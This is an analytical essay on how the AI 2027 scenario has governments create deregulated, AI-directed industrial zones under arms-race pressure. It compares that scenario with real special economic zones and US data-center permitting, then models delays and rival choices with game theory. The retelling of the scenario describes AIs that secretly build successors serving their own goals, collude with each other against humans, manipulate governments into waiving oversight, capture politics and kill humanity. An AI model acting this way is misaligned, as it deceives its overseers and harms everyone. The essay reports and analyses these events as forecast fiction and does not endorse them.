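# The national-security case for deregulated, AI-run industrial zones in scenario forecasts, and how US data center policy compares

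## Background: scenario forecasts, special economic zones and building permits

A scenario forecast is a concrete story, with specific dates, of how the future might go, written to be as accurate as possible. In some scenarios about superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, governments set up zones where they waive red tape and let an AI direct the factories and labs. The main reason the characters give is an arms race between the United States and China. The United States has no such zones, but since 2025 it has been speeding up permits for data centers and opening federal land to them, a policy that can be compared with the scenarios.

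### Scenario forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year, with a Chinese rival only months behind. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, published it on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

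The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. The ending they reached first is now the race ending, in which a committee votes to keep using an AI that researchers suspect of working against them. In the AI Futures Project's summary, that AI's successor later kills everyone. The team later added the slowdown ending, which branches from the same meeting, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

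The AI Futures Project says, beside the scenario, that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. Its *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers, so the numbers are loose. Each exercise is a four-hour role-playing game in which 8 to 14 people play companies and governments. Such games are good at turning up moves that a lone author would miss, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely any move is, since the players start from a situation the designers chose. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, which the project considers the last point that comes close to a robust prediction, and the zones appear after that.

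In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people a definite hypothesis to argue with. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. A reader can therefore take the scenario seriously and still think that any particular late event, such as a president establishing a special economic zone, probably won't happen as described.

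AI 2027 explicitly presents both its race ending and its slowdown ending as forecasts, not recommendations, although its authors think slowing down is the better choice. When a character argues that regulations must give way because China is close behind, the authors are predicting that officials will find the argument persuasive, not claiming that it is sound.

They have also changed their minds about dates more than once. Kokotajlo thought the year in the title was the most likely, but by publication his median (the date by which he put the odds at even) had already moved to 2028. His co-authors' medians were mostly later, and in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario. AI progress then seemed to slow. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks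 the group's medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

The movement reversed during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, they brought their medians forward by about a year and a half because coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous several months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The biggest change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive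 in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their largest piece of evidence was a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. They read it as implying that AI already makes progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

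That vindicates the early part of the story, but it concerns research, which happens inside data centers. The zones depend on how fast anyone can build factories, and the November forecast gives little evidence on that. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander himself wrote that he was skeptical of the scenario's pace of industrial automation, though he deferred to colleagues who had studied it more closely.

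### Special economic zones

In the same post, Alexander explains the zones as a natural solution for a world that has superintelligences but an unchanged economy. The AIs would get some land, perhaps a desert, and could build there without "the normal human regulations". He calls these special economic zones, an existing term for an older and more ordinary institution.

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area where business, tax, labor or permitting rules differ from those in the rest of the country. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 of them in *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of its 2019 investment report. It included only places with a clear boundary, their own regulatory regime and some infrastructure support. This excludes ordinary industrial parks, which follow the same law as the rest of the country. Ports that left foreign traders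 largely alone go back centuries. Modern zones appeared in the 1960s, with Shannon in Ireland usually considered the first, and multiplied from the 1980s as poorer countries set out to manufacture for export.

Zones most often relax customs duties, followed by taxes. Many also offer easier terms for land, licenses, foreign ownership or employment, and the looser employment terms have given some zones a reputation for poor working conditions.

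Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong, is the most famous special economic zone. Its founding document, the National People's Congress' *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980), has only 26 articles. A company in the zone paid 15 percent income tax and no import duty on machinery or raw materials. It could hire foreign managers and dismiss workers under the terms of their contracts. A single provincial committee examined investment projects, issued the registration and land-use certificates, and took charge of the roads, water and power supply. In return, companies had to sell their products abroad unless the committee agreed otherwise.

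Article 2 kept Chinese law in force inside the zones except where the regulations specifically provided otherwise. Article 22 required companies to keep working conditions safe and hygienic. Shenzhen therefore remained under Chinese law, with a short list of exceptions that the national legislature had approved in advance.

Shenzhen's output rose from 270 million yuan in 1980 to 3.68 trillion in 2024, according to China Daily's *Pioneering Shenzhen SEZ to continue spearheading reform and opening-up* (2025). China Daily is a state newspaper, and inflation accounts for part of the rise, but Shenzhen did grow from a small town into one of the world's great manufacturing cities. It is harder to say how much of this growth the special rules caused. UNCTAD's researchers found that zones around the world had mixed results and that many stood half empty for decades. They credited the East Asian successes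 largely to governments that used zones to cluster related industries. Relaxing rules within a zone is evidently not enough to produce growth like Shenzhen's.

The United States has 262 special economic zones by UNCTAD's count, far more than any other developed economy. They are foreign-trade zones, which a city, county or port authority typically sets up with a license from a federal board. They offer relief from tariffs and customs paperwork, but a factory inside one needs the same air permit as a factory outside. The AI-run zones in the scenarios would have much broader exemptions, and an AI would plan production and instruct the workers and robots. Shenzhen is some precedent for the broad exemptions, but not for having an AI run the zone.

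### Permissions for a large American site

The rules a site could be exempted from are federal laws that apply to particular features of a project, and the separate requirements of state and local governments. No federal statute licenses a data center as such, according to the legal summary in Ungovr's *United States*, and the same is true of most factories.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It applies to a company's building project if there is a federal nexus, meaning a link that brings a federal agency into the decision. Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025) lists federal money, federal land for the site or its power plant, and the need for a permit to fill wetlands as such links. The full study is called an environmental impact statement, but a shorter environmental assessment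 may be enough if the agency doesn't expect significant effects. Agencies can also create categorical exclusions, which are classes of actions they have found normally need no detailed study. NEPA controls only the procedure, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a project will do may still approve it.

The same link may require the agency to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. A site may also need further permissions even if it has no other connection with the federal government.

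| Permission | What it covers | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA study | Environmental effects of a federal action | The federal agency taking the action |
| Species consultation | Harm to endangered species from a federal action | That agency and a federal wildlife service |
| Wetland permit | Filling wetlands or streams | Federal, with a state certification of water quality |
| Air permits | Emissions from turbines and backup generators | Usually a state or district agency, under federal law |
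| Water permits | Withdrawals, wastewater, runoff from construction | Mostly state agencies, partly under federal law |
| State environmental review | Similar ground to NEPA, in states with such a law | State and local agencies |
| Zoning and building approvals | Land use, noise, traffic, grading, construction | City or county |
| Grid connection | Drawing or supplying power | The utility, with federal regulators for the wholesale grid and state ones for much of the rest |

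State, tribal and local agencies issue many of the permits required under the federal Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act, using authority that the federal government has delegated to them. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, pointed out that state requirements under these laws may also apply to more of a data center's energy infrastructure than the federal approvals do. Some states also have a "little NEPA" of their own, and the law firm commentary on LexBlog gives the California Environmental Quality Act as an example.

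Two similar sites can therefore need quite different permits and reviews. A project that leases federal land needs some kind of NEPA review. A privately funded project on private farmland with no wetlands may not need one at all, so abolishing NEPA would not help such a project. Its approval may depend instead on the county zoning board and the local utility. *Permitting the AI Buildout*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns developers that local moratoria and zoning conditions can materially affect their schedules.

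### Waiving a rule and fast-tracking a review

A government can speed up a project by waiving a legal requirement or by fast-tracking a review. A waiver exempts the project from the requirement, while fast-tracking shortens or simplifies a review that still has to take place. Suppose a site's gas turbines need an air permit, which normally takes a year to issue. If the agency fast-tracks the application, it may decide in four months, but the turbines must meet the same emission limits as before. If the government waives the requirement, the company can install the turbines immediately and has no emission limit to meet.

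Supporters and opponents of faster construction often treat fast-tracking and deregulation as the same thing. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its regulations to speed up permitting, which on its face is fast-tracking. The EPA later decided not to write national standards for AI data centers. That decision was neither fast-tracking nor deregulation, because it left existing obligations in force, as Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* explains.

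One practical difference between a faster permit and a waiver is what a neighbor can still sue over. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both let private citizens sue to enforce them, and the litigation survey in Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) covers such suits against data centers. A faster permit doesn't remove that risk, because the legal duty still applies. If the duty were validly waived, the neighbor would have to challenge the waiver itself.

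Categorical exclusions are hard to classify as either fast-tracking or waivers. Legally, an exclusion counts as fast-tracking, because the agency complies with NEPA by placing the project in a class it has already judged to be normally harmless. To someone who wanted a detailed study of the site, it feels much like a waiver, and the Legal Planet post describes exclusions as exempting parts of a project from the requirements. But an exclusion removes only the study. The emission limits, the wetland permit and the county's zoning code still apply, whereas the zones in the scenario are supposed to free the builder from rules of that sort as well.

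## How governments come to create the zones in AI 2027

The first special zone in AI 2027 is a fortified Chinese computing site that appears in mid-2026. Nothing in the story suggests that it relaxes any rules. Zones where governments waive red tape appear in 2028, in both endings, once an AI is capable enough to run them.

### The computing zone at Tianwan

In AI 2027, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He starts to nationalize AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with an enormous data center for DeepCent and secure offices and housing for its researchers.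 More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there. By February 2027, the zone holds 40 percent of the country's AI computing power, equivalent to about two million Nvidia H100 chips, and draws 2 gigawatts of power.

That same month, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the US President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has cut the site's external connections and sealed its teams off from one another. A year later, in the slowdown ending, the Americans' most promising targets are still outside the data center: the chip deliveries, the power supply and the few people involved.

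Tianwan keeps outsiders out, and its researchers presumably live under tighter rules than before, whereas the later zones need investors, suppliers and huge numbers of workers to come in. All of the zones begin with a government that fears a rival's AI, though in Tianwan's case that government's country is the one that is behind.

### The race ending

The committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI, Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and it quickly impresses the committee with prototypes of how it could use more autonomy to improve power plants, lobby the government to reduce bureaucratic obstacles for OpenBrain, and help the military win the arms race.

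In AI 2027, China is by then three months behind the United States. Its General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty that pauses AI development, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the US shouldn't stop while it is winning. He agrees, and the race continues.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build terrifying weapons, including new drones, hypersonic missiles and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises American weapons that could resist them. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. To speed up their military buildup, both countries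 then create networks of special economic zones for new factories and labs, where AI is "central planner and red tape is waived".

AI 2027 leaves open whether Agent-5's warning is true. Earlier in the same chapter, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other's interests against the humans, so they are already allies of a sort when they frighten their governments about each other. By 2029 both countries do have swarms of poisonous drones and new missiles, but each has by then spent months arming against the other, so a reader can't tell how much of the threat existed before the AIs described it.

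The story also doesn't specify who first suggests the zones. Kokotajlo described that step to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences present superb research on how they could transform the economy in one year if he did what they asked. If he does nothing, regulations will stretch the same changes over ten years, and the president also has China to consider. Kokotajlo thought the president would clearly be very sympathetic. In this account, the AI itself asks for the regulations to be waived, and the government also helps it get money, raw materials and human labor.

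### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of replacements, starting with one whose reasoning humans can read. The second, Safer-2, is aligned, meaning it has the goals its makers intended. By February 2028 its successor, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the President asks it for advice on geopolitics.

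Safer-3 sets out several strategies:

- The United States could keep its AIs bottled up. If China meanwhile put its own to work throughout its economy and military, China would end up with an overwhelming advantage.
- It could race ahead until it was able to crush China militarily or destroy it from the inside. China might notice and go to war first, possibly with nuclear weapons.
- It could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted and left more time to handle the transition.

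According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's full text, Safer-3 still worries about losing control of its successors for reasons nobody has thought of. It believes it could reduce that risk if it had more leeway to be cautious, which a deal could provide. After consulting his advisors and the committee, the President chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this the "We win, they lose" strategy, after a line from the investor Marc Andreessen. DeepCent-1 is making similar arguments in China, and both countries announce special economic zones where a robot economy can grow quickly without the usual red tape.

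In the slowdown ending, nobody tricks the American government. The President has a peaceful option, and his AI has given him a reason to take it. The United States is also ahead. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, its AI speeds up research more, and American hacking is slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. In the race ending, the United States is also ahead when it turns down China's offer. In both endings, the leading country sets its own rules aside because it fears the country behind it.

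In AI 2027, governments create the zones in both endings, whether or not the AI is trustworthy, so the scenario does not treat deception as necessary. This doesn't establish that the zones would appear either way, because the same team wrote both endings and both have a Chinese rival close behind. The endings are closer to two variations of one forecast than to two independent forecasts, and neither covers what would happen without the rival.

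In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that competition with China was only part of the motive for a robot economy, and that the rest was money. A company that had built superintelligence would already have repaid its investors many times over, and they would be eager to fund whatever it wanted to build next. He thought international regulation could slow this down, but he didn't expect any.

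### Inside a zone

In the race ending, once the zones exist, they quickly draw trillions of dollars from Wall Street and workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The workers come for enormous salaries and a share of the equity. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building a factory. They need the help because Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of anything they have seen.

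The slowdown ending is much the same. Its zones are running by May 2028, three months after the announcement. AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Other AIs phone every supplier and potential supplier to track the parts the factories need or might need. By June, factories around the world are working day and night, with shifts of new recruits who follow instructions.

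The AI needs human workers because it starts with very few robots. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company could at first pay millions of people to work in its zones, including people who know nothing about construction. A superintelligence would watch through each worker's phone and correct every mistake as it happened. People would do the physical work until the factories had made enough robots to replace them.

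In the zones, an AI is the "central planner", a term that usually means a government office that decides what each factory in a country will make. Private investors put up the money and take the profits. The factories seem to change hands through ordinary purchases. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it could pay for the car plants it wants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that the plants' owners are desperate to work with OpenBrain anyway. The footnote also mentions "government backing" without describing it, but the government never seizes a car plant in the scenario.

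The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their output goes into building more factories. The two governments started the zones to arm themselves, and building factories first serves that goal if industrial capacity grows fast enough. If capacity doubles every year, a government that spends two years building factories before it switches to weapons will have four times as many factories to make them in. An AI that wants physical power for itself would choose the same policy, so the factories alone wouldn't reveal whether the zone was serving the government's plan or the AI's. The balance is similar in the slowdown ending, where the Pentagon gets first priority but most of the new robots go to factories and construction sites.

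### The production figures

The slowdown ending bases its estimate of robot production on American car production, which is about a million vehicles a month. Assuming a robot takes up about as much factory capacity as a car, a company that bought and converted 10 percent of the car factories might be able to make 100,000 robots a month. The story then has production heading for a million a month by mid-2028, without itemizing where the extra capacity comes from.

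In the race ending, the zones reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If the slowdown ending's projection holds, its more cautious America reaches that rate about six months earlier, probably because its zones open earlier in the year. The race ending also doesn't separate American production from Chinese production.

The million robots a month in AI 2027's slowdown ending include autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, not just humanoids. AI 2027 notes that many of them can't move and are really new kinds of machine tool. This broad definition makes the number easier to believe, and it fits a plan whose main product is more factories.

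The AI Futures Project estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous. In the scenario, it grows faster because it can buy from the human economy. This effect is greatest at the beginning, when the zones are small and there is plenty of existing equipment to take apart and reuse.

The project estimates that the present world economy doubles about every 20 years, and that growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 32. Dividing 20 years by 32 gives a doubling time of seven to eight months, which is consistent with an economy that would double in a year on its own and grows somewhat faster through trade.

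The estimate of a year comes partly from a rough calculation about cars. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor. If it weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet, it weighs about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

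This is a weak argument for a one-year doubling time. The Shanghai factory assembles most of that weight from steel, batteries and electronics made by other companies, which have their own factories, mines and power plants. An economy that copies itself has to copy all of those too, and machine tools are harder to make than car doors. Allowing a year instead of five months leaves some time for this, but the calculation doesn't show how much is needed. AI 2027 does say that all of this is hard to predict.

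They also considered much faster growth. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks and algae in hours, so self-copying systems with doubling times that short are physically possible. He offered this as an upper limit on the growth rate, not a forecast for 2028.

To estimate the speed of the initial conversion, Kokotajlo and his colleagues started with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and production rose by orders of magnitude. They then guessed that superintelligent managers could do something similar about five times as fast. Kokotajlo argued that Elon Musk seems to build things perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, which suggests that human managers are not close to any natural limit. If a superintelligence were at least twice as fast as Musk, it would be at least four times as fast as the other industrialists.

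The wartime precedent is evidence, but the factor of five is mostly a guess about talent. A brilliant manager can stop a crew from waiting for parts, but it is less clear how much even a superintelligent one could shorten the time a supplier needs to make a large transformer. Douthat, drawing on his experience of writing about zoning, made a similar objection. He said the AI might know how to build a robot factory, but people would still control the land and the supply chains. He would bet on five to ten years between the AI finding the best design and large numbers of factories producing the robots. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, partly because of the zones.

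On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes skeptics who expect factory build times and regulations to keep AIs from changing the economy quickly. AI 2027 answers this objection with the zones, where superintelligences closely direct the work to shorten build times and governments waive regulations. But the waivers probably don't speed up production beyond the factor of five. When Rodriguez asked about delays from changing regulations, Kokotajlo suggested that the wartime comparison already accounted for them. The production figures therefore depend on governments removing regulatory obstacles about as readily as they did in the 1940s. If they don't, it should take longer to reach a million robots a month.

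### After the peace deal

In the race ending, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop their arms buildup and replace both of their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. The agreement is a sham, because the old AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own interests so that they don't have to fight each other. But both governments believe in the peace, so the reason they gave for the zones no longer applies.

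In AI 2027, the existing zones are overcrowded with robots and factories by late 2029, and new ones appear all around the world. According to the scenario, it is easy to win support for new zones because early investors are now trillionaires. The zones also have a new purpose, as their drones are speeding up the manufacturing needed for space exploration.

By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the areas where humans live. AI 2027 says expansion into those areas would have met resistance earlier, because the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. But the AI, Consensus-1, has little trouble getting permission now that trillions of dollars are at stake and it has completely captured government and the media. It builds factories and solar panels around people, across prairies and icecaps, for about three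 months before killing them.

Consensus-1 could overpower humanity at any time in this period, yet it still asks for permission, and somebody with formal authority still grants it. Nobody ever proposes closing the zones or restoring the old rules. A government that waived its rules because of an emergency would presumably need to decide when the emergency was over, but AI 2027 includes no such decision.

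Investors help keep the zones alive, but by 2029 a hostile AI controls the politics, and it would probably find another argument for them if the money ran out. The slowdown ending, in which the government's AI is loyal, would be a fairer test of whether the zones outlast an arms race. In that ending, the two countries agree to a treaty in July 2028, tensions fall, and the arms buildup slows. The number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially in October. But AI 2027 doesn't mention the zones again after May, so it is unclear whether the exemptions continue, spread or stop mattering.

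### Which rules the governments waive

AI 2027 never lists the rules that the governments set aside. The race ending mentions waived red tape and the slowdown ending uses the phrase "without the usual red tape", but neither names a statute, agency or type of permit. The scenario gives no location or size for the American zones, and no date on which the exemptions expire. Congress doesn't vote on the zones, and no court, state or neighbor challenges them.

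*AI 2027* gives legal details for some government actions, but not for the creation of the zones. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close rival AI projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and a footnote explains why the companies don't sue.

One hint about who might act comes from a footnote to February 2027, in which the AI Futures Project describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President to stop OpenBrain. The White House, however, can help the company by cutting red tape and preempting state legislation. The footnote comes a year before the zones and concerns OpenBrain's position in general, but it suggests that the AI Futures Project imagines the executive branch waiving rules and overriding the states where necessary.

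"Red tape" usually means tedious procedure, such as forms, studies and waiting periods, but it can also mean the regulations themselves. If the zones remove only procedure, a factory there needs no permit but must still keep its emissions below the legal limit, which the broader reading would remove as well. Kokotajlo's comments to Douthat favor the broader reading, since he spoke of "zero red tape" and of delays from "all the regulations". Alexander's description of land without the normal human regulations also supports it. The pollution of 2030 is weaker evidence, because by then the AI controls the government and could ignore any limits that remained.

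The same expression appears earlier in the story, when AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must and fantasizes about someone cutting the red tape so that the business can take off. The regulations stand for the principles that OpenBrain tried to train into the AI, such as honesty. AI 2027 therefore acknowledges that a rule with a serious purpose can look like red tape to whoever has to follow it.

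Outside the zones, ordinary regulation continues. In the race ending, new medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at unprecedented speed in 2028, though still painfully slowly. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent assistants help the agency review them faster without waiving the rules. AI 2027 doesn't explain why a government with such assistants would waive the rules for factories instead of having the AIs process the permits. An AI could write an environmental study in minutes, and another could check it. That wouldn't remove every delay, but it would weaken the argument that the only choice is one year without rules or ten years with them.

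Neither ending of AI 2027 mentions labor law, so the governments may or may not have waived minimum wages, safety standards or limits on working hours. Little in the story requires a waiver. The workers earn very high salaries and come voluntarily, and the factories that run around the clock do so in shifts. An AI that watches a worker through a camera and explains where to put each part is not obviously breaking any law. Readers may still infer that the governments waive labor law, because Kokotajlo spoke of all regulations and because some real special economic zones have loosened employment rules.

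## The arms-race argument for waiving rules

In both endings of AI 2027, governments waive rules because they are afraid of what a rival will build. No character sets out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises and a conclusion:

1. Industry run by advanced AI would give a state decisive military power.
2. That industry would grow very fast, so even a short delay would leave a state far behind.
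3. Ordinary rules about building and running factories would cause such a delay.
4. The rival state will not wait.
5. Therefore, the state should waive the rules.

The arms-race argument holds that a rule must give way on security grounds, because obeying it would let a rival gain a dangerous lead. It doesn't require anyone to think the rule is bad. An official could believe that air permits save lives and are well worth the usual wait, and still conclude that the country must waive them during an arms race. The argument can therefore persuade people who would oppose deregulation in normal times, but it stops applying if the rival stops racing.

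### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the arms-race argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay series. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He expected an intense industrial mobilization, with American electricity production growing by tens of percent. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists his claim that superintelligence will be the most important national defense project the United States has.

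Aschenbrenner also thought that permitting, utility regulation and NEPA reviews stretched projects of a few years to a decade or more. He wanted broad deregulation so that the country could power its AI at home instead of in Middle Eastern autocracies. He was writing mainly about data centers and power plants, and he wanted to change the rules nationwide, not just inside a zone. Part of his reason was safety, because a country with a two-year lead can stop to check its AI, which a two-month lead probably wouldn't allow.

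Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025. The research note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect rival states to compete for the military technologies this would make possible. If the growth is fast, they think a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

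Forethought's account barely mentions regulation. In its first stage, AIs direct human workers, much as in AI 2027's zones. Forethought says this could spread quite quickly in principle, but that the actual pace will depend on regulation, how adaptable people are and other human factors. It doesn't recommend waiving any rules, and it gives a reason not to hurry. Many routes to an AI takeover involve an AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would, other things being equal, bring the danger sooner. Someone can therefore accept what Forethought says about power and speed and still reject the waivers.

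In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described a similar argument that he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. That is only an argument for continuing at the present speed, whereas the zones would require the government to remove existing protections in order to go faster.

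### What a delay costs

Suppose two states have equal industrial capacity, which can double every T years, and one starts growing d years late. After t years, the state that started on time has 2^(t/T) times its original capacity, and the late one has 2^((t−d)/T) times. The ratio between them is 2^(d/T), which doesn't depend on t, so a one-time delay leaves the late state behind by the same factor for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

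| Doubling time | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 20 years | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

If capacity doubles every year, as AI 2027 roughly estimates for a fully autonomous economy, a two-year delay leaves a state with a quarter of its rival's capacity. If it doubles every 20 years, as the world economy does now, the same delay puts the rival only about 7 percent ahead. An official could therefore accept a two-year review today and reject one in the scenario without being inconsistent.

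Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year from the ratio of capital to output, whereas AI 2027 used a comparison with a car factory. American manufacturers use about two dollars of physical capital for every dollar of value they add in a year. If all of that value were new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar thought AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that running day and night would outweigh the labor costs they had left out.

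The note is presented as rough, and its calculation assumes that a dollar of breakfast cereal could have been a dollar of machine tools. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. At that rate, a two-year delay would put the rival ahead by a factor of only 1.26.

A rule that delays every new factory does more damage over time than a rule that delays the whole zone once. Suppose each generation of plant waits a further six months for its permits, so the doubling time rises from 1 year to 1.5. After t years, a rival without these delays is ahead by a factor of 2^(t − t/1.5) = 2^(t/3), which is 2 after three years and 4 after six. A single six-month study at the beginning would put the zone behind by a constant factor of 1.41. On this arithmetic, a government worried about a race should care most about permits that each building needs separately. It could replace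 many of them with a single approval of a standard design for the whole zone, without waiving the limits the design has to meet.

Even so, the calculation probably overstates how much the repeated wait would slow growth. It assumes that growth stops while an application is pending, but the existing factories would still be running. If they made the machines for the next plant in the meantime, a six-month wait would add less than six months to the doubling time.

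A state that starts ahead can absorb some delay without losing its lead. If the United States began nine months before China and capacity doubled every year, it would have 1.68 times China's capacity. A six-month delay would reduce that to 1.19 times. A larger industrial base has the same effect as an earlier start. If China started with twice as many robot factories, the United States would need a head start of one doubling time to draw level. RAND, the policy research organization, warns that Chinese dominance of robotics would amplify national security risks.

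The formula also assumes steady growth, but Forethought expects growth to accelerate, with the growth rate doubling after between one and five doublings of the robot stock. If the leading state's doubling time had been six months for the past two years, a two-year delay would put the late state behind by a factor of 16. But once limited land and ore slow the leader's growth, the late state catches up, so a temporary lead is decisive only if the leader uses it before then.

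### Two states deciding at once

The rival faces the same choice, but the claim that it will not wait treats its behavior as fixed. In the example below, each state can keep its rules or waive them. The payoffs are illustrative, with the state in the left-hand column listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival keeps rules | Rival waives rules |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps rules** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
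| **State waives rules** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by waiving its rules, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its rules, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival waives them. So both waive and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept their rules. In this situation, a prisoner's dilemma, the security justification is correct about each state's own interest. A promise to keep the rules wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it.

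These payoffs leave out AI takeover, which would harm both states no matter whose AI was responsible. Suppose the expected loss to each state is 2 if one of them waives its rules and 2.4 if both do. A takeover that costs 20 on this scale would produce those losses if its probability were 10 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. Subtracting them gives a different game:

| | Rival keeps rules | Rival waives rules |
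|---|---|---|
| **State keeps rules** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **State waives rules** | 2, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

A state now does better by keeping its rules if its rival keeps them (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), but it still does better by waiving them if its rival does (−0.4 instead of −1). Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to keep its rules.

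Whether a state should keep its rules depends on p, the probability that its rival keeps its own. Keeping them is worth 3p − (1 − p) on average, and waiving them is worth 2p − 0.4(1 − p), so keeping is better when p is above 0.375. With these numbers, a state should keep its rules even if it thinks the rival will probably waive its own, as long as it sees about a 40 percent chance that the rival won't.

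The best choice depends on the numbers assumed. If the expected losses were only 0.5 and 0.6, waiving would again be best whatever the rival did. That may be roughly how the President sees the choice in the slowdown ending, where he has an AI he can trust. If the two states' AIs instead posed independent risks of 10 percent each, the combined risk would be 19 percent and the expected loss 3.8. Each state would then get −1.8 if both waived, and keeping the rules would be best whatever the rival did.

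A hawk would object that a payoff of 1 for losing the race is much too high. If the payoff for losing to China were −5 before counting the takeover risk, and the expected losses were still 2 and 2.4, a state would need to be 87 percent sure that China would keep its rules. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how much worse losing to the other country is than winning, and how likely an AI is to defeat both countries.

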